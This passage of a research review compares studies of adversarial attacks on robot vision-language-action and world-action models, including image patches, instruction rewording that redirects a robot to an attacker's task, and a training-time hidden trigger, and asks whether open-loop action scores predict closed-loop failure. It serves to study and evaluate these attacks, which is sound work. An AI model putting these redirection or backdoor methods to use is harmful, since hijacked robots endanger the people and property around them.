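BadWAM lowers success by 36.6 and 32.3 points on two models, compared with clean rollouts. Random noise alone lowers it by 27.1 and 23.2 points, nearly three quarters as much. Optimising the perturbation adds only about nine points on each model, so it is hard to agree with Li and colleagues that random perturbations are "much weaker". If the noise condition had the usual 800 rollouts, a nine-point difference is too large to be due to chance on these tasks. Li and colleagues emphasise a fall from 96.5% to 43.1%, but that is on a third model, where noise needn't account for the same share.

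### Which errors can the policy undo?

Random noise explains much less of the damage in *TAPDreamer* (Lu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which attacked FastWAM, another world-action model, with one fixed patch covering about 6.5% of the image. Over all 40 LIBERO tasks, the patch cut FastWAM's success rate from 97.65% to zero, while a random patch of the same size and position left it at 81.45%. The attack patch worked only in the position it was optimised for. Moving it unchanged to another corner of the image left success between 93.5% and 95%.

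To see what the patch does to the actions, Lu and colleagues compared clean and patched outputs at the same physical state, before the two rollouts could diverge. The patch suppressed lifting, biased the hand downwards and pushed the gripper command towards opening. A simple formula describes most of the effect on the hand's movement:

patched command ≈ (1 − w) × clean command + w × fixed target

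The target is the same for all states, and w sets how strongly the patch pulls towards it. A fit of this kind explained 78.2% of the variation across 1,500 pairs of commands. The pairs come from states in shared rollouts, so they provide less evidence than 1,500 independent episodes would.

The harm from an error of this kind depends on its direction and on what the robot is doing. A downward pull prevents a lift if the gripper has just closed on the bowl. Opening the gripper drops the bowl if the arm is carrying it, but does no harm if the arm is still moving toward the bowl. The size-matched controls of Wu and colleagues would rarely produce this combination by chance, which fits the idea that their unexplained gap depends partly on the choice of components. This explanation is still a guess, because the two studies used different models and patches.

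Lu and colleagues also removed their patch partway through rollouts. At the first query without the patch, the gripper command shifted back towards closing, so its bias depended on the patch being in view. The physical consequences varied more. The policy could correct some errors in the hand's position, but a dropped or misplaced object could stay where it was, and a missed chance to grasp might not return. Some tasks still succeeded after 20 attacked queries.

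The stage of the task also matters when there is no attacker. In the benchmark of Li, Zhao and colleagues, the policy LingBot-VA recovered in 86.4% of the RoboTwin trials in which the hand was badly positioned while approaching an object, but in only 21.7% of those in which it was badly positioned while placing one. Another policy, Fast-WAM, recovered in 65.2% of the placing trials, so whether an error can be undone depends on the policy as well as the scene.

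Success from ordinary starting states predicts this ability poorly. On the LIBERO part of the benchmark, the policy UnifoLM completed 98.8% of tasks from the start but 48.0% from the mid-task states. π0.5 completed fewer from the start (94.2%) but more from the mid-task states (64.4%). Two policies with equal success rates when not attacked could therefore differ considerably in how well they recover from a temporary attack.

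Li, Zhao and colleagues also found that policies rarely recovered from states that came from their own failures. On RoboTwin, they recovered in 15% to 20% of trials, while the best of the other policies recovered in 58% to 70%. Selection explains part of this gap, because each state comes from a rollout in which the original policy had failed, and picking the best of several alternatives favours the alternatives. Still, the other policies' successes show that recovery was possible from many of those states. The same test could be applied to the attacked states of Wu and colleagues, because their recovery rate of 36.2% measures what OpenVLA-OFT can do, not what is physically possible.

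Returning to an earlier state also helps. When π0.5 started 30 steps before the chosen point, its recovery rate rose from 64.4% to 74.0%. A simulator can rewind the whole scene this way, but moving a physical robot's arm back would leave a dropped bowl on the floor.

OpenVLA-OFT chooses its actions from the current observation, so a clean image immediately removes the patch's direct influence. Other policies can carry the damage in their memory too. In *ARB4WM*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested agents that keep a running internal estimate of the scene, which an altered image can corrupt for later steps. They attacked either the first or the second half of each episode on four control tasks. One agent, R2-Dreamer, had an average robustness score of 0.749 when they attacked the first half and 0.808 when they attacked the second, where 1 would mean a perfect score at every pixel limit.

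*ARB4WM* attributes the difference partly to corrupted memory. But an early attack also leaves more time for its physical consequences to reduce the score, so the comparison doesn't separate the two causes. Clearing the agent's memory at the halfway point, while leaving the robot where it is, would show how much of the lasting damage comes from corrupted memory.

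## Does producing the attacker's chosen action produce the attacker's chosen task?

A patch that pulls the hand down and opens the gripper can ruin a task, but it can't make the robot put the bowl on the stove. To do that, the robot has to reach for the bowl, grasp it, lift it, carry it, line it up and let go, and the attack has to produce a different action at each stage. An attack could therefore produce one chosen action on almost every image and never make the robot complete the task the attacker wants.

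### Failure, a chosen action and a chosen task

A failed task doesn't show that the attacker controlled the robot's actions. *SteerTrace* (2026), which attacks world-action models, compared its attack with random noise and BadWAM, which both lowered the success rate of some models but didn't steer the actions to the target.

Making a policy output a chosen action isn't the same as making the robot perform a chosen task. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) describes a patch that made OpenVLA fail every LIBERO rollout when the attacker knew the model's parameters, and the policy's output usually matched the target action. The researchers also tested a printed patch on a real arm instructed to put a slice of bread into a basket. The patch drove the arm to the target action, and the arm then stayed still. It resumed the task when the researchers removed the patch and stopped again when they put it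 back. The trial gave no evidence that the patch could make the arm do a different task.

One repeated action is enough to cause failure, though. *TrojanWorld* (2026) illustrates this with two agents that react to a hidden trigger planted during training. In one task, the target action moved the arm away before it had opened a drawer. In the other, the action undid what the agent had already achieved. The trigger was visible for only 16% of each episode, and both failures remained after it disappeared. These cases are illustrative, so they don't show how often either kind of failure occurs.

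### Errors that work against the attacker

Errors that grow from step to step help an untargeted attack but are a problem for a targeted one, because any departure from the behaviour that completes the attacker's task can make that task fail. For example, if putting a bowl on a stove has six stages and the attack has an independent 90% chance of completing each one, it completes the whole task only 53% of the time.

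Puthumanaillam and colleagues derive a condition under which a targeted attack must succeed. Imagine a reference controller that can do the attacker's task from the same starting state. Let εₖ be the difference between the attacked policy's action at query k and the action the reference controller would take in that same state. After K queries, the gap between the attacked robot's state and the end state of the reference controller's own rollout is at most

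L × Σ αᴷ⁻¹⁻ᵏ εₖ, summed from k = 0 to K − 1

L is how far one unit of action error can move the state, and α is the factor by which an existing gap can grow or shrink between queries. Suppose L is 1 and the action is off by 0.1 cm at each of 20 queries. The final gap is then at most 0.5 cm if α is 0.8, 2 cm if α is 1, and 5.7 cm if α is 1.1. If the bowl still counts as on the stove when it is 3 cm off, the attack is certain to succeed in the first two cases but could fail in the third.

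Each εₖ belongs to a state that the attacked robot actually reaches, so closely matching a recording of the attacker's task doesn't make this sum small. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and Puthumanaillam and colleagues acknowledge that its assumptions can fail when contact begins or ends. This is a serious restriction for manipulation, because grasping depends on contact.

### Recorded targets and execution feedback

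Ye and colleagues compared two ways of preparing an image attack that redirects the robot to another task. Their offline baseline fits the perturbation to a recording of a successful attempt at the attacker's task. Their own method, TRACO, runs the attacked policy in the simulator. It then gives the same model the attacker's instruction in the states the attacked policy reached, and refits the perturbation to the actions the model outputs.

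Ye and colleagues compared four perturbations in a single scene. The three prepared offline had lower squared action error on the recorded images than TRACO's. When Ye and colleagues ran all four, the three offline ones strayed further from the target path and failed, while TRACO's completed the attacker's task. An open-loop test would therefore have ranked the only successful attack last. The scene serves as motivation for the method, so it doesn't show how common such reversals are.

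In their main experiments, Ye and colleagues tested five VLA variants on LIBERO. For each variant, they used five task pairs, each with a user's task and an attacker's task. Each pair had ten layouts for preparing the attack and five test rollouts per layout, so each percentage for a policy comes from 250 rollouts. ASR here is the share of rollouts that complete the attacker's task.

| Policy | Whole image, offline | Whole image, feedback | Patch, offline | Patch, feedback |
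|---|---|---|---|---|
| PI | 54.8% | 89.2% | 56.0% | 69.6% |
| GR00T | 63.2% | 96.4% | 36.0% | 50.8% |
| LangForce | 76.4% | 89.6% | 68.8% | 69.2% |
| FAST | 11.6% | 56.8% | 48.4% | 58.8% |
| OFT | 28.4% | 94.0% | 23.6% | 19.2% |
| Mean | 46.9% | 85.2% | 46.6% | 53.5% |

On ten further layouts not used to prepare the attack, the mean rose from 43.2% to 75.9% for whole-image perturbations and from 46.2% to 50.6% for patches. Most of the whole-image gain therefore carried over to new layouts, while the patch gain was already small on the layouts used to prepare the attack. The two settings use different task pairs, so the table doesn't show that patches are inherently harder to improve. All the patch pairs involve picking up and placing an object, whereas the whole-image pairs also include opening a drawer and turning on a stove.

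Random noise made the robot do the attacker's task in at most 0.4% of rollouts for any policy. This is an advantage of targeted criteria over failure rates. Earlier experiments found that noise alone can make a policy fail quite often, but it hardly ever makes the robot do a specific other task.

In the whole-image setting with PI, the offline attack took about 396 minutes per task to prepare, compared with 89 for TRACO, including its rollouts, so a smaller computing budget doesn't explain the weaker offline results. But TRACO also keeps whichever perturbation completed the attacker's task most often during preparation, and some of its lead could come from this selection. A fairer comparison would use an offline attack that also produced several perturbations and kept the best one after trial rollouts.

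### Fresh targets and the choice of states

TRACO changes two things at once. It renews the target actions for the states the attack now reaches, and it chooses which of those states to concentrate on. Ye and colleagues separated the two on PI:

| Targets and states | Whole image, preparation layouts | Whole image, new layouts | Patch, preparation layouts | Patch, new layouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
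| Fixed targets, random states | 43.6% | 35.2% | 50.4% | 49.6% |
| Fresh targets, random states | 58.4% | 54.8% | 64.8% | 62.4% |
| Fresh targets, states chosen by progress | 89.2% | 79.6% | 69.6% | 67.2% |

The choice of states matters because one perturbation has to work at every step, and a change that improves how the robot places an object can spoil the grasp that has to come first. TRACO therefore concentrates on the point where the attacked robot stops following a successful path, while still fitting the earlier points that led there. With states chosen this way, progress increased from one round to the next in 61.6% of comparisons and decreased in 7.7%. With random states, it increased in 27.5% and decreased in 21.9%.

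On the preparation layouts, the choice of states accounts for about 31 of the 46 points gained in the whole-image setting. For patches, most of the gain comes from fresh targets instead, which account for about 14 of the 19 points.

The offline attack from the previous table is a stronger baseline than the "fixed targets" row, reaching 54.8% and 56.0% on PI. Fresh targets at random states improved on it by only 3.6 points for whole images and 8.8 for patches. The comparison is rough because the amount of optimisation differed, but it suggests that outdated targets are only part of what limits offline attacks.

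Even states from earlier rounds of the same attack can be outdated. When Ye and colleagues mixed them in, whole-image ASR on the preparation layouts fell from 58.4% to 36.4%, which is no better than with fixed targets. DAgger, the training method of Ross and colleagues, also keeps old states, but it retrains a whole policy, and a single perturbation probably has much less capacity to fit states that the robot no longer visits.

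Ye and colleagues also checked whether fresh targets reduced the action error on images the policy sees while under attack. They collected rollouts under both the fixed-target and the fresh-target perturbation, then measured both perturbations on all the images from these rollouts. The fresh-target perturbation had 30% lower squared error on average, and lower error in 42 of 50 combinations of task and layout. Unlike in the single-scene illustration, lower action error went with more completed tasks. The difference is that these images came from attacked rollouts instead of a recording.

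### Where feedback did not help

For patches on OFT, the ASR was 23.6% offline and 19.2% with feedback. The gap is only 11 rollouts out of 250, so it could be chance, but the ASR was also lower with feedback on the new layouts (18.0%, against 23.2% offline). Feedback had no visible benefit for these patches, although it raised OFT's whole-image ASR from 28.4% to 94.0%. It also barely changed the ASR for patches on LangForce.

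The OFT result looks slightly different if the score is the path of the hand. Ye and colleagues compare the attacked path with a successful path for each task. Apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, their score is

(distance to user's path − distance to attacker's path) / (sum of the two distances)

The path score is 1 if the hand exactly follows the attacker's path and −1 if it exactly follows the user's. For OFT patches on the preparation layouts, the score rose from 0.110 to 0.125 with feedback, even though the robot completed the attacker's task less often. This is possible because the hand can closely follow the attacker's path with nothing in the gripper.

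TRACO also measures progress by the position of the hand, which Ye and colleagues acknowledge doesn't show whether a grasp has worked. They also say that fresh targets help only if the model itself could still do the attacker's task from the state it is in. Either limitation could explain the OFT result, and the experiments don't distinguish between them.

Which output an attack targets can matter more than feedback. InstructVLA, which Ye and colleagues tested in the simulator SimplerEnv, writes out its reasoning before it acts. An offline patch fitted only to the actions had a success rate of 8.8% on the preparation layouts and 9.6% on new ones. With feedback, these rates were 12.8% and 7.2%. Fitting the patch to the written reasoning as well gave a success rate of 64.0% offline and 72.8% with feedback, but paraphrasing the user's instruction cut the 72.8% to 19.6%.

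Offline fitting is therefore often insufficient, but it can still work. On LangForce, the offline whole-image attack completed the attacker's task in 77.6% of rollouts on new layouts, so a defender can't dismiss an attack just because it was fitted only on recordings. Feedback usually made the attacks stronger, including in a small trial with printed patches on a real arm.

### One altered instruction for a whole rollout

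The same distinction between actions and tasks applies to attacks on the instruction. *Adversarial Attacks on Robotic Vision Language Action Models* (Jones, Robey and colleagues, 2025) showed that text added to an instruction can make OpenVLA output a chosen low-level action. According to Puthumanaillam and colleagues, the text needs to be added only once, at the start, and its effect can last for many steps while the camera image changes.

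An effect that lasts is still different from a redirected task. If the text keeps the hand moving left for 40 steps, it has persisted very well, but the bowl hasn't gone anywhere. That is why Puthumanaillam and colleagues judge their own attack by where the objects end up. These are their averages over the four LIBERO suites:

| Policy | User's task failed | Attacker's outcome reached | Both (ASR) |
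|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 94.6% | 93.2% | 91.8% |
| MolmoAct | 95.7% | 94.8% | 93.4% |
| π0.5 | 98.4% | 98.1% | 97.5% |
| Octo | 91.5% | 90.1% | 88.6% |
| SmolVLA | 96.1% | 95.3% | 94.7% |
| GR00T-N1 | 98.0% | 97.6% | 96.8% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 95.0% | 94.6% | 93.9% |
| π0-FAST | 96.9% | 96.2% | 95.6% |
| VLA-0 | 84.4% | 83.7% | 82.8% |

Almost every rollout that failed the user's task also ended in the attacker's outcome. Part of this apparent precision comes from how the researchers searched. For each episode, they looked for a new wording, tested up to 128 candidates in that episode, and scored the final choice from the same starting state. Policies with random elements also kept a fixed random seed. Because the search selected for the attacker's outcome, it would return few wordings that only caused failure.

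The percentages therefore mean that most of the starting states tested have at least one wording that redirects the policy. They don't show how often a wording found for one layout would work in another, though Ye and colleagues tested this kind of transfer for images. For OpenVLA, a plain request for the attacker's task worked only 69.4% of the time before the researchers excluded episodes in which the policy couldn't do both tasks.

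There is better evidence that the attack redirects more than the first movement. When Puthumanaillam and colleagues compared instructions on images from attacked rollouts, the altered instruction produced actions closer to the attacker's task than to the user's over most of the rollout. The effect was especially clear where the two tasks require different movements.

They also varied the search for π0.5 on LIBERO-Goal. Random alterations that met the wording rules gave an ASR of 11.7%. A search that scored candidates on fixed observations reached 54.8%, and the full method reached 95.1%. Without the step that adds images from attacked rollouts, the full method reached 79.3%, so those images account for about 16 points of the 40-point difference between the fixed-observation search and the full method. As with TRACO, offline scoring achieved much of the full method's ASR, and fresh states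 explain only part of the rest.

Some of the paper's numbers are inconsistent. The suite-by-suite results give 97.9% for the same model and suite that the paper elsewhere reports at 95.1%. The reported count of 41.6 policy queries per successful attack for the full method also seems too low. By the paper's definition, this count includes a clean rollout, a rollout with the attacker's plain request and a final check. At five actions per query, three rollouts of 100 steps would take 60 queries before any search. The attack probably needs many more queries than reported, though this doesn't directly affect the success rates.

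Correcting the spelling of the instruction before it reached the policy reduced the attack success rate from 95.1% to 31.8%, and replacing the instruction with the nearest known command reduced it to 7.4%. In both cases, the attacker searched again with the defence in place.

### A fixed patch and a human operator

In the attacks described so far, the altered image content or wording stays the same throughout the rollout. Yin and colleagues let a human operator change it while the robot is running. They prepared four patches for each of several diffusion policies, which are smaller than most VLAs and generate actions by gradually refining random noise. Each patch biases the robot's movement in one direction.

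They first tested the patches open-loop on 300 images per task. A patch succeeded on an image if it shifted the average action from the clean output in the intended direction. Then they gave operators a goal the policy had never learned to reach. The ranges in the table cover three methods of generating actions.

| Task | Action shifted in the right direction | Goal reached with a fixed patch fitted to target actions | Goal reached by an operator switching patches |
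|---|---|---|---|
| PushT (pushing a block in 2D) | 98.5–99.2% | 0 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| DeliverDrone (simulated drone) | 99.5–100% | 0 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| SimNav (simulated indoor navigation) | 65.8–70.3% | 0 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| RealNav (physical wheeled robot) | 74.5–97.3% | 0 of 40 | 40 of 40 |

In SimNav, the patches shifted the action the wrong way on about three images in ten, yet the operators reached the goal every time. They could see where the robot was going and correct it, so not every patch had to work. The operators were all researchers, and 40 successes in 40 trials are compatible with a true success rate of about 91%, but the errors on single images clearly didn't stop them from reaching the goal reliably.

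The zeros in the table are weaker evidence about fixed attacks than they appear. Yin and colleagues obtained the target actions by moving the goal and taking the actions the policy then output. In PushT, moving the goal barely changed those actions, and the policy failed all 40 attempts at the shifted goals without any patch. The fixed patch was therefore fitted to actions that would not have reached the attacker's goal anyway. Ye and colleagues avoided this problem by using recordings of successful attempts, and their offline attacks often worked.

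A second PushT experiment isolates the effect of switching. Both conditions used the same direction patches, with ten paired trials per direction. In one condition a single patch stayed in place for 150 steps, and in the other an operator switched patches on and off. The researchers measured drift away from the intended axis, such as vertical movement when the command was "right". Drift grew rapidly with the fixed patch and stayed low with the operator, a statistically significant difference in all four directions. The fixed-patch drift occurred even though the patches shifted individual actions in the intended direction about 99% of the time.

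Both conditions are closed-loop tests, although Yin and colleagues call the fixed one "open-loop". Only the attacker's behaviour differs. Using rollouts to prepare an attack is a separate matter again:

| Attack | Prepared with attacked rollouts? | Changes during the test rollout? | Closed-loop test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline image attack (Ye and colleagues) | No | No | Yes |
| TRACO (Ye and colleagues) | Yes | No | Yes |
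| Altered instruction (Puthumanaillam and colleagues) | Yes | No | Yes |
| Fixed direction patch (Yin and colleagues) | No | No | Yes |
| Operator switching patches (Yin and colleagues) | No | Yes | Yes |

A closed-loop test of a fixed patch can therefore miss what an attacker could do with the same patches by watching the robot and switching between them. That attacker needs much more access, since Yin and colleagues inserted the patches digitally into the live camera feed while the operator watched the robot. The fixed-patch test would be more relevant to an attacker who could only stick a printed patch to a wall.

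## Does an open-loop score predict the closed-loop result?

A researcher can test more than ten thousand image pairs with the resources needed for 500 rollouts, so an open-loop score would be very useful if it predicted how the rollouts end. It could do so in three ways. The score might predict the size of the effect, so that a given action deviation always reduces the number of successes by about the same amount. It might rank attacks on one policy from weakest to strongest. Or it might rank policies by how much the same attack reduces their performance.

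A score can do well on one of these and badly on another. Suppose a researcher runs three attacks on two policies, P and Q. (The numbers are invented, and "added failures" is the rise in the failure rate in percentage points.)

| Attack | Deviation, P | Added failures, P | Deviation, Q | Added failures, Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 10 | 0.15 | 5 |
| B | 0.10 | 60 | 0.30 | 20 |
| C | 0.20 | 95 | 0.40 | 70 |

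The deviation ranks the attacks correctly on both policies, but it always ranks the policies in the wrong order. Q has larger deviations but fewer failures, perhaps because it corrects its errors well. The deviation also predicts the size of the effect poorly, since a deviation of 0.10 adds 60 points on P and one of 0.15 adds 5 on Q. The score could help someone decide which attack to test in rollouts, but anyone using it to choose the safer policy would wrongly pick P.

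### A driving study with both tests

*ReasonBreak* (Teymoorianfard, Petit and colleagues, May 2026) reports attack success rates from open-loop and closed-loop tests of two NVIDIA driving VLAs, Alpamayo1 and Alpamayo1.5. Both models output a short piece of written reasoning and a path for the car. The researchers slightly garbled the text input, for instance by changing capital letters or scrambling words, and left the camera images unchanged. They counted changes to the path and the reasoning separately.

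| What changed | Alpamayo1, open-loop | Alpamayo1, closed-loop | Alpamayo1.5, open-loop | Alpamayo1.5, closed-loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory | 33.6% | 72% | 11.5% | 48% |
| Reasoning | 83.6% | 48–62% | 42.2% | 40–44% |

(The open-loop reasoning figures are for the reasoning as a whole. The closed-loop ranges cover several aspects of it, such as the object the model mentions and the action it plans.)

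Both tests rank Alpamayo1 as the more vulnerable model. They disagree about the size of the effect, and in opposite directions for the two outputs. However, the tests differ in much more than whether the car moves:

| | Open-loop | Closed-loop |
|---|---|---|
| Material | 195 recorded samples | 50 simulated clips |
| Garbled inputs | Up to 100 per sample, and one success is enough | One at random per step |
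| Trajectory error | Average distance between predicted and true path | Distance between the car's actual and true position |
| Threshold | 1 m more than without the attack | 0.5 m more than without the attack |

The search gives the open-loop attacker a large advantage. If one random corruption had a 1% chance of success, an attacker with 100 independent tries would succeed 63% of the time. The closed-loop attacker had no search, but had a lower threshold to meet. When Teymoorianfard and colleagues raised that threshold to 1 m, trajectory ASR fell to 58% for Alpamayo1 and 34% for Alpamayo1.5. These rates are still well above the open-loop ones, even without a search, so accumulating errors probably contributed. But the percentages aren't comparable even at equal thresholds, because the open-loop threshold applies to an average over a predicted path and the closed-loop threshold applies to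 a stretch of actual driving. At 3 m, the closed-loop rate for Alpamayo1 is 32%, almost the same as its open-loop rate at 1 m.

The fall in reasoning ASR is less certain because a table in the appendix doesn't match the main text. At what the paper describes as its default setting, the table gives closed-loop rates of 78–90% for Alpamayo1 and 76–82% for Alpamayo1.5. If the table is right, the reasoning attacks succeeded almost as often closed-loop as open-loop on Alpamayo1, and far more often closed-loop on Alpamayo1.5. Reasoning would then be the easier target in both tests, whereas in the main text's figures the trajectory is easier to attack closed-loop.

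### Subtracting the drift that was already there

A simulated car strays from the recorded path even without an attack. Teymoorianfard and colleagues therefore score what they call excess deviation:

Δₜ = D(o′ₜ, rₜ) − D(oₜ, rₜ)

Here o′ₜ is the attacked output at step t, oₜ is the output in the rollout without an attack, and rₜ is the reference. For a trajectory, D is the distance between two positions of the car. An attack succeeds if the average of Δₜ exceeds the threshold over a long enough run of consecutive steps.

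Suppose the clean car is 0.8 m from the reference at some point and the attacked car is 1.1 m from it. Subtracting the clean car's distance leaves 0.3 m, which is below the 0.5 m threshold. Without the subtraction, the full 1.1 m would count as the attack's effect.

The appendix states the rule a little differently, requiring each of four consecutive steps to exceed the threshold. Excesses of 0, 0, 0 and 2.4 m would pass the averaged version but fail this one. The difference probably had little effect, because Alpamayo1's trajectory ASR stayed at 72% whether the researchers required two consecutive steps or six.

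Excess deviation would also suit robot arms, but it can miss an attack's effect. If the clean car is 1 m to the left of the reference and the attacked car is 1 m to the right, the excess is zero even though the cars are 2 m apart. The simulator's randomness can cause the opposite error. Two clean rollouts of the same clip can differ, and a rule based on the worst stretch of the drive will sometimes count that difference as a successful attack. Scoring a second clean rollout as though it were attacked would show how often this happens.

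### What driving research found earlier

Driving researchers studied the same problem, without attackers, years before VLAs. In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) trained a varied set of models to predict a steering angle from a camera image. They measured each model's error on recordings, then had it drive to assigned destinations in the CARLA simulator, with 25 trips per evaluation. They correlated the error with the share of trips completed, the distance covered towards the goal and the distance driven between infractions.

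The correlation between a model's error on recorded data and its driving quality was surprisingly weak. Two models with the same error could drive very differently, and a model with a very low error could still drive terribly. The correlation was especially low in the most common set-up, which uses expert driving recorded by a single forward-facing camera.

Codevilla and colleagues found two ways to strengthen it. One was to measure the error on images from cameras that face 30 degrees to the left or right. These images look rather like the view from a car that has turned off course, so they probably test the corrections that matter in a rollout. The other was to replace the mean squared error. Their best alternatives correlated with driving more than 60% better. One of the metrics they tried adds up errors over consecutive frames before taking their size:

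(1/n) Σᵢ | Σₜ (aᵢ₊ₜ − âᵢ₊ₜ) vᵢ₊ₜ |

Here a is the expert's steering angle, â is the model's, v is the car's speed, and the inner sum runs over a short stretch of driving. Errors to the left and right cancel, while a constant bias accumulates, so this metric would distinguish alternating pushes from constant ones in the earlier bowl example. It still can't measure how well a policy corrects its errors.

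This evidence concerns the ranking of models that make ordinary mistakes, so it doesn't show how well recorded error ranks attacks on a single model, where the differences in error may be much larger. Driving research hasn't settled the original question since then, either. *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (2025) still describes it as unclear whether offline evaluation reflects performance on the road, and notes that earlier work rarely considered more than simplistic settings. It proposes another metric for recorded data, one that doesn't need detailed information about surrounding traffic.

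In a more extreme case, *Robots That Take Initiative* reports that household robots' methods for anticipating a person's needs scored well offline but very poorly in closed-loop tests, and some created more work than they saved. The simulated person in those tests also reacts to the robot, which adds a source of error that a tabletop task lacks.

### Larger deviations or more harmful ones?

Attackers usually optimise some offline objective, so a better objective might make offline success more likely to lead to task failure. It could raise the failure rate by producing larger action deviations, or by producing deviations that do more harm for their size. In the second case, the old deviation score would predict the outcome less well.

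Tae and Lee (2026), in *DRIFT*, published in August, attacked π0 and π0.5. Both models turn random noise into an action chunk over ten refinement steps, and the DRIFT patch disturbs only the first. For comparison, Tae and Lee optimised one patch to change the final actions (their version of UADA) and another to change the output of the image encoder (EDPA). They prepared the patches on 696 wrist-camera images saved from unattacked LIBERO-Spatial rollouts, and then ran 100 rollouts per suite. Their ASR is the share of the clean policy's successes that the attack removes. These are averages over the four suites and three random seeds:

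| Attack | NAD, π0 | ASR, π0 | NAD, π0.5 | ASR, π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random patch | 3.6% | 3.7% | 2.7% | 6.5% |
| UADA | 4.3% | 13.2% | 3.9% | 30.5% |
| EDPA | 5.4% | 25.3% | 2.1% | 1.5% |
| DRIFT | 8.5% | 99.8% | 20.0% | 99.3% |

NAD, the normalised action discrepancy, ranks the four attacks correctly on each model, but it is much worse at predicting the size of the effect. DRIFT's NAD on π0 is about 1.6 times EDPA's, but its ASR is four times as high. On π0.5, DRIFT's NAD is more than twice what it was on π0, but its ASR is the same because it was already near its maximum. NAD also does not rank the suites correctly. On π0, the three weaker patches all have a larger NAD on LIBERO-Spatial than on LIBERO-Long, but remove fewer successes on LIBERO-Spatial.

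Some of the averages combine patches with very different results. UADA's ASR for π0.5 on LIBERO-Spatial is 34.7%, with a standard deviation of 46.2 points over the three seeds. One patch that made the policy fail every task and two that made it fail almost none would give exactly these figures. Plotting each patch separately would be a better test of NAD than comparing averages.

Tae and Lee calculate NAD during rollouts, where no recorded action exists, by comparing the attacked output with the clean policy's output for the same observation. This NAD can help explain a failure, but it can't replace the rollouts because it requires them. In another experiment, which comes closer to a real prediction, they optimised a separate patch against each of the ten refinement steps and tracked how much each one disturbed the model on saved images. The patches for the first six steps broke nearly all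 tasks, while those for the last four broke almost none, and the disturbance on saved images split the patches at the same point. The six successful patches all had an ASR near 100%, so the experiment can't show whether the disturbance would also have ranked them by ASR.

Much of DRIFT's advantage may come from larger deviations. The UADA patch was optimised for action deviation but produced only half as much as DRIFT, so its low ASR is mainly a failure of optimisation and doesn't show that large deviations are harmless. Disturbing more steps at once weakened the attack, because the changes that disturb different steps partly conflict. Patches optimised against the first three steps had an average ASR of 77.5%.

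How DRIFT rollouts fail helps explain why such a small NAD can accompany near-total failure. In five rollouts that Tae and Lee examined, the gripper closed within the first seven steps, long before the arm reached the bowl. A patch that completely reversed the gripper command and left the other six components unchanged would produce an NAD of only 14%. Failure also set in abruptly as Tae and Lee raised the limit on how far the patch's pixels could move from their starting values. The ASR was at most 8.2% for limits up to 0.05, then jumped to 97% at 0.1.

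### The same deviation on another task

Pan, Guo and colleagues (2026) compare objectives more cleanly in *Breaking Flow-Matching Embodied Policies with Trajectory-Coupled Adversarial Perturbations*. They attacked π0.5 on three LIBERO-Spatial tasks, recomputing the alteration each time the policy received a new image. One version of the attack targets only the actions the arm is about to execute. The other, called TPCA, also targets the refinement steps that lead to those actions. Everything else is the same, including the amount of computation. "Shift" is the average distance between clean and attacked actions, and "lost" is the drop in success rate in percentage points.

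| Task | Pixel limit | Shift, actions only | Lost | Shift, TPCA | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3/255 | 1.41 | 98 | 1.91 | 98 |
| 1 | 2/255 | 0.94 | 87 | 1.43 | 91 |
| 1 | 1/255 | 0.21 | 17 | 0.48 | 38 |
| 2 | 2/255 | 0.39 | 22 | 0.63 | 35 |
| 2 | 1/255 | 0.17 | 0 | 0.29 | 2 |
| 3 | 2/255 | 0.54 | 43 | 0.92 | 47 |
| 3 | 1/255 | 0.18 | 0 | 0.35 | 5 |

TPCA shifts the actions more than the simpler attack in every row. It also causes more failures in every row but the first, where the policy almost always fails under both attacks. But its shifts don't seem more harmful than the simpler attack's shifts of similar size. On task 1, TPCA lowered success by 91 points with a shift of 1.43, while the simpler attack, with a looser pixel limit, lowered it by 98 points with a shift of 1.41. The new objective apparently made the actions easier to shift without changing how the size of the shift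 relates to failure.

The shift and the loss have a correlation of about 0.93 over the 14 combinations in this table, but tighter pixel limits reduce both numbers at once, which almost guarantees a high correlation. The prediction can still be far off for an individual task. A shift of 0.94 came with a loss of 87 points on task 1, while a shift of 0.92 came with a loss of 47 on task 3. The rates are also rough. Pan and colleagues state that they ran three trials for each of eight or nine seeds, but the results they plot for single seeds come in steps of 0.2, which would take five trials.

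Whether an open-loop score appears to predict the closed-loop loss can depend on how the loss is expressed. For one of the policies in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities*, the trajectory deviation was 0.19 on the easy version of a laptop-opening task and 0.24 on the hard version. The attack cut success from 57% to 25% on the easy version and from 34% to 3% on the hard one. The losses are nearly equal in percentage points (32 and 31), so the deviation looks uninformative. As a share of the success rate without the attack, however, the losses are 56% and 91%, and the larger deviation goes with the larger loss.

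### Patches from the first frames

In the first-frames study, Wang and colleagues changed the objective in a different way. Their patch draws the model's attention away from the objects named in the instruction and pushes the arm towards a sharply curved path. They describe curvature as a practical stand-in for irregular motion and don't claim it measures task failure. Patches prepared from 30 frames had an average ASR of 81.0% over the four suites. With the same frames and number of optimisation steps, UADA, UPA and the targeted attack TMA reached 58.9%, 55.9% and 55.0%.

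Both parts of the objective contributed. On LIBERO-Long, the attack success rate fell from 86.6% to 73.0% without the part that bends the path, and to 58.5% without the part that redirects attention.

These results show that the choice of offline objective affects how well a patch works on later, unseen frames, but not whether action deviation predicted the improvement. At the first patched frame on LIBERO-Long, Wang and colleagues' patch changed the direction of movement by 30 to 60 degrees in most cases. They don't report the same measurement for the three baselines, so it's unclear whether the better patch caused a larger change in direction or a more damaging one.

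In this study, the ASR is the failure rate. With ten frames, the UADA baseline reaches only 12.0% on LIBERO-Long, but in other studies OpenVLA failed about 45% of LIBERO-Long rollouts without any attack. Either this study excluded episodes that the clean policy fails, or its set-up differed considerably from the others.

### Which manipulation studies report both?

Several studies report an action-level score and a rollout result for the same attacks, but few of the scores come from recorded images:

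| Study | Action-level score | Where the images come from |
|---|---|---|
| Wang, Han and colleagues | NAD against recorded actions | Recordings |
| Yin and colleagues | Share of actions shifted in the intended direction | Recordings |
| Ye and colleagues | Squared error against target actions | A recording (one scene) and attacked rollouts |
| Tae and Lee | NAD against clean actions | Attacked rollouts |
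| Pan and colleagues | Shift of the executed actions | Attacked rollouts |
| Li and colleagues | Action distance | Attacked rollouts |

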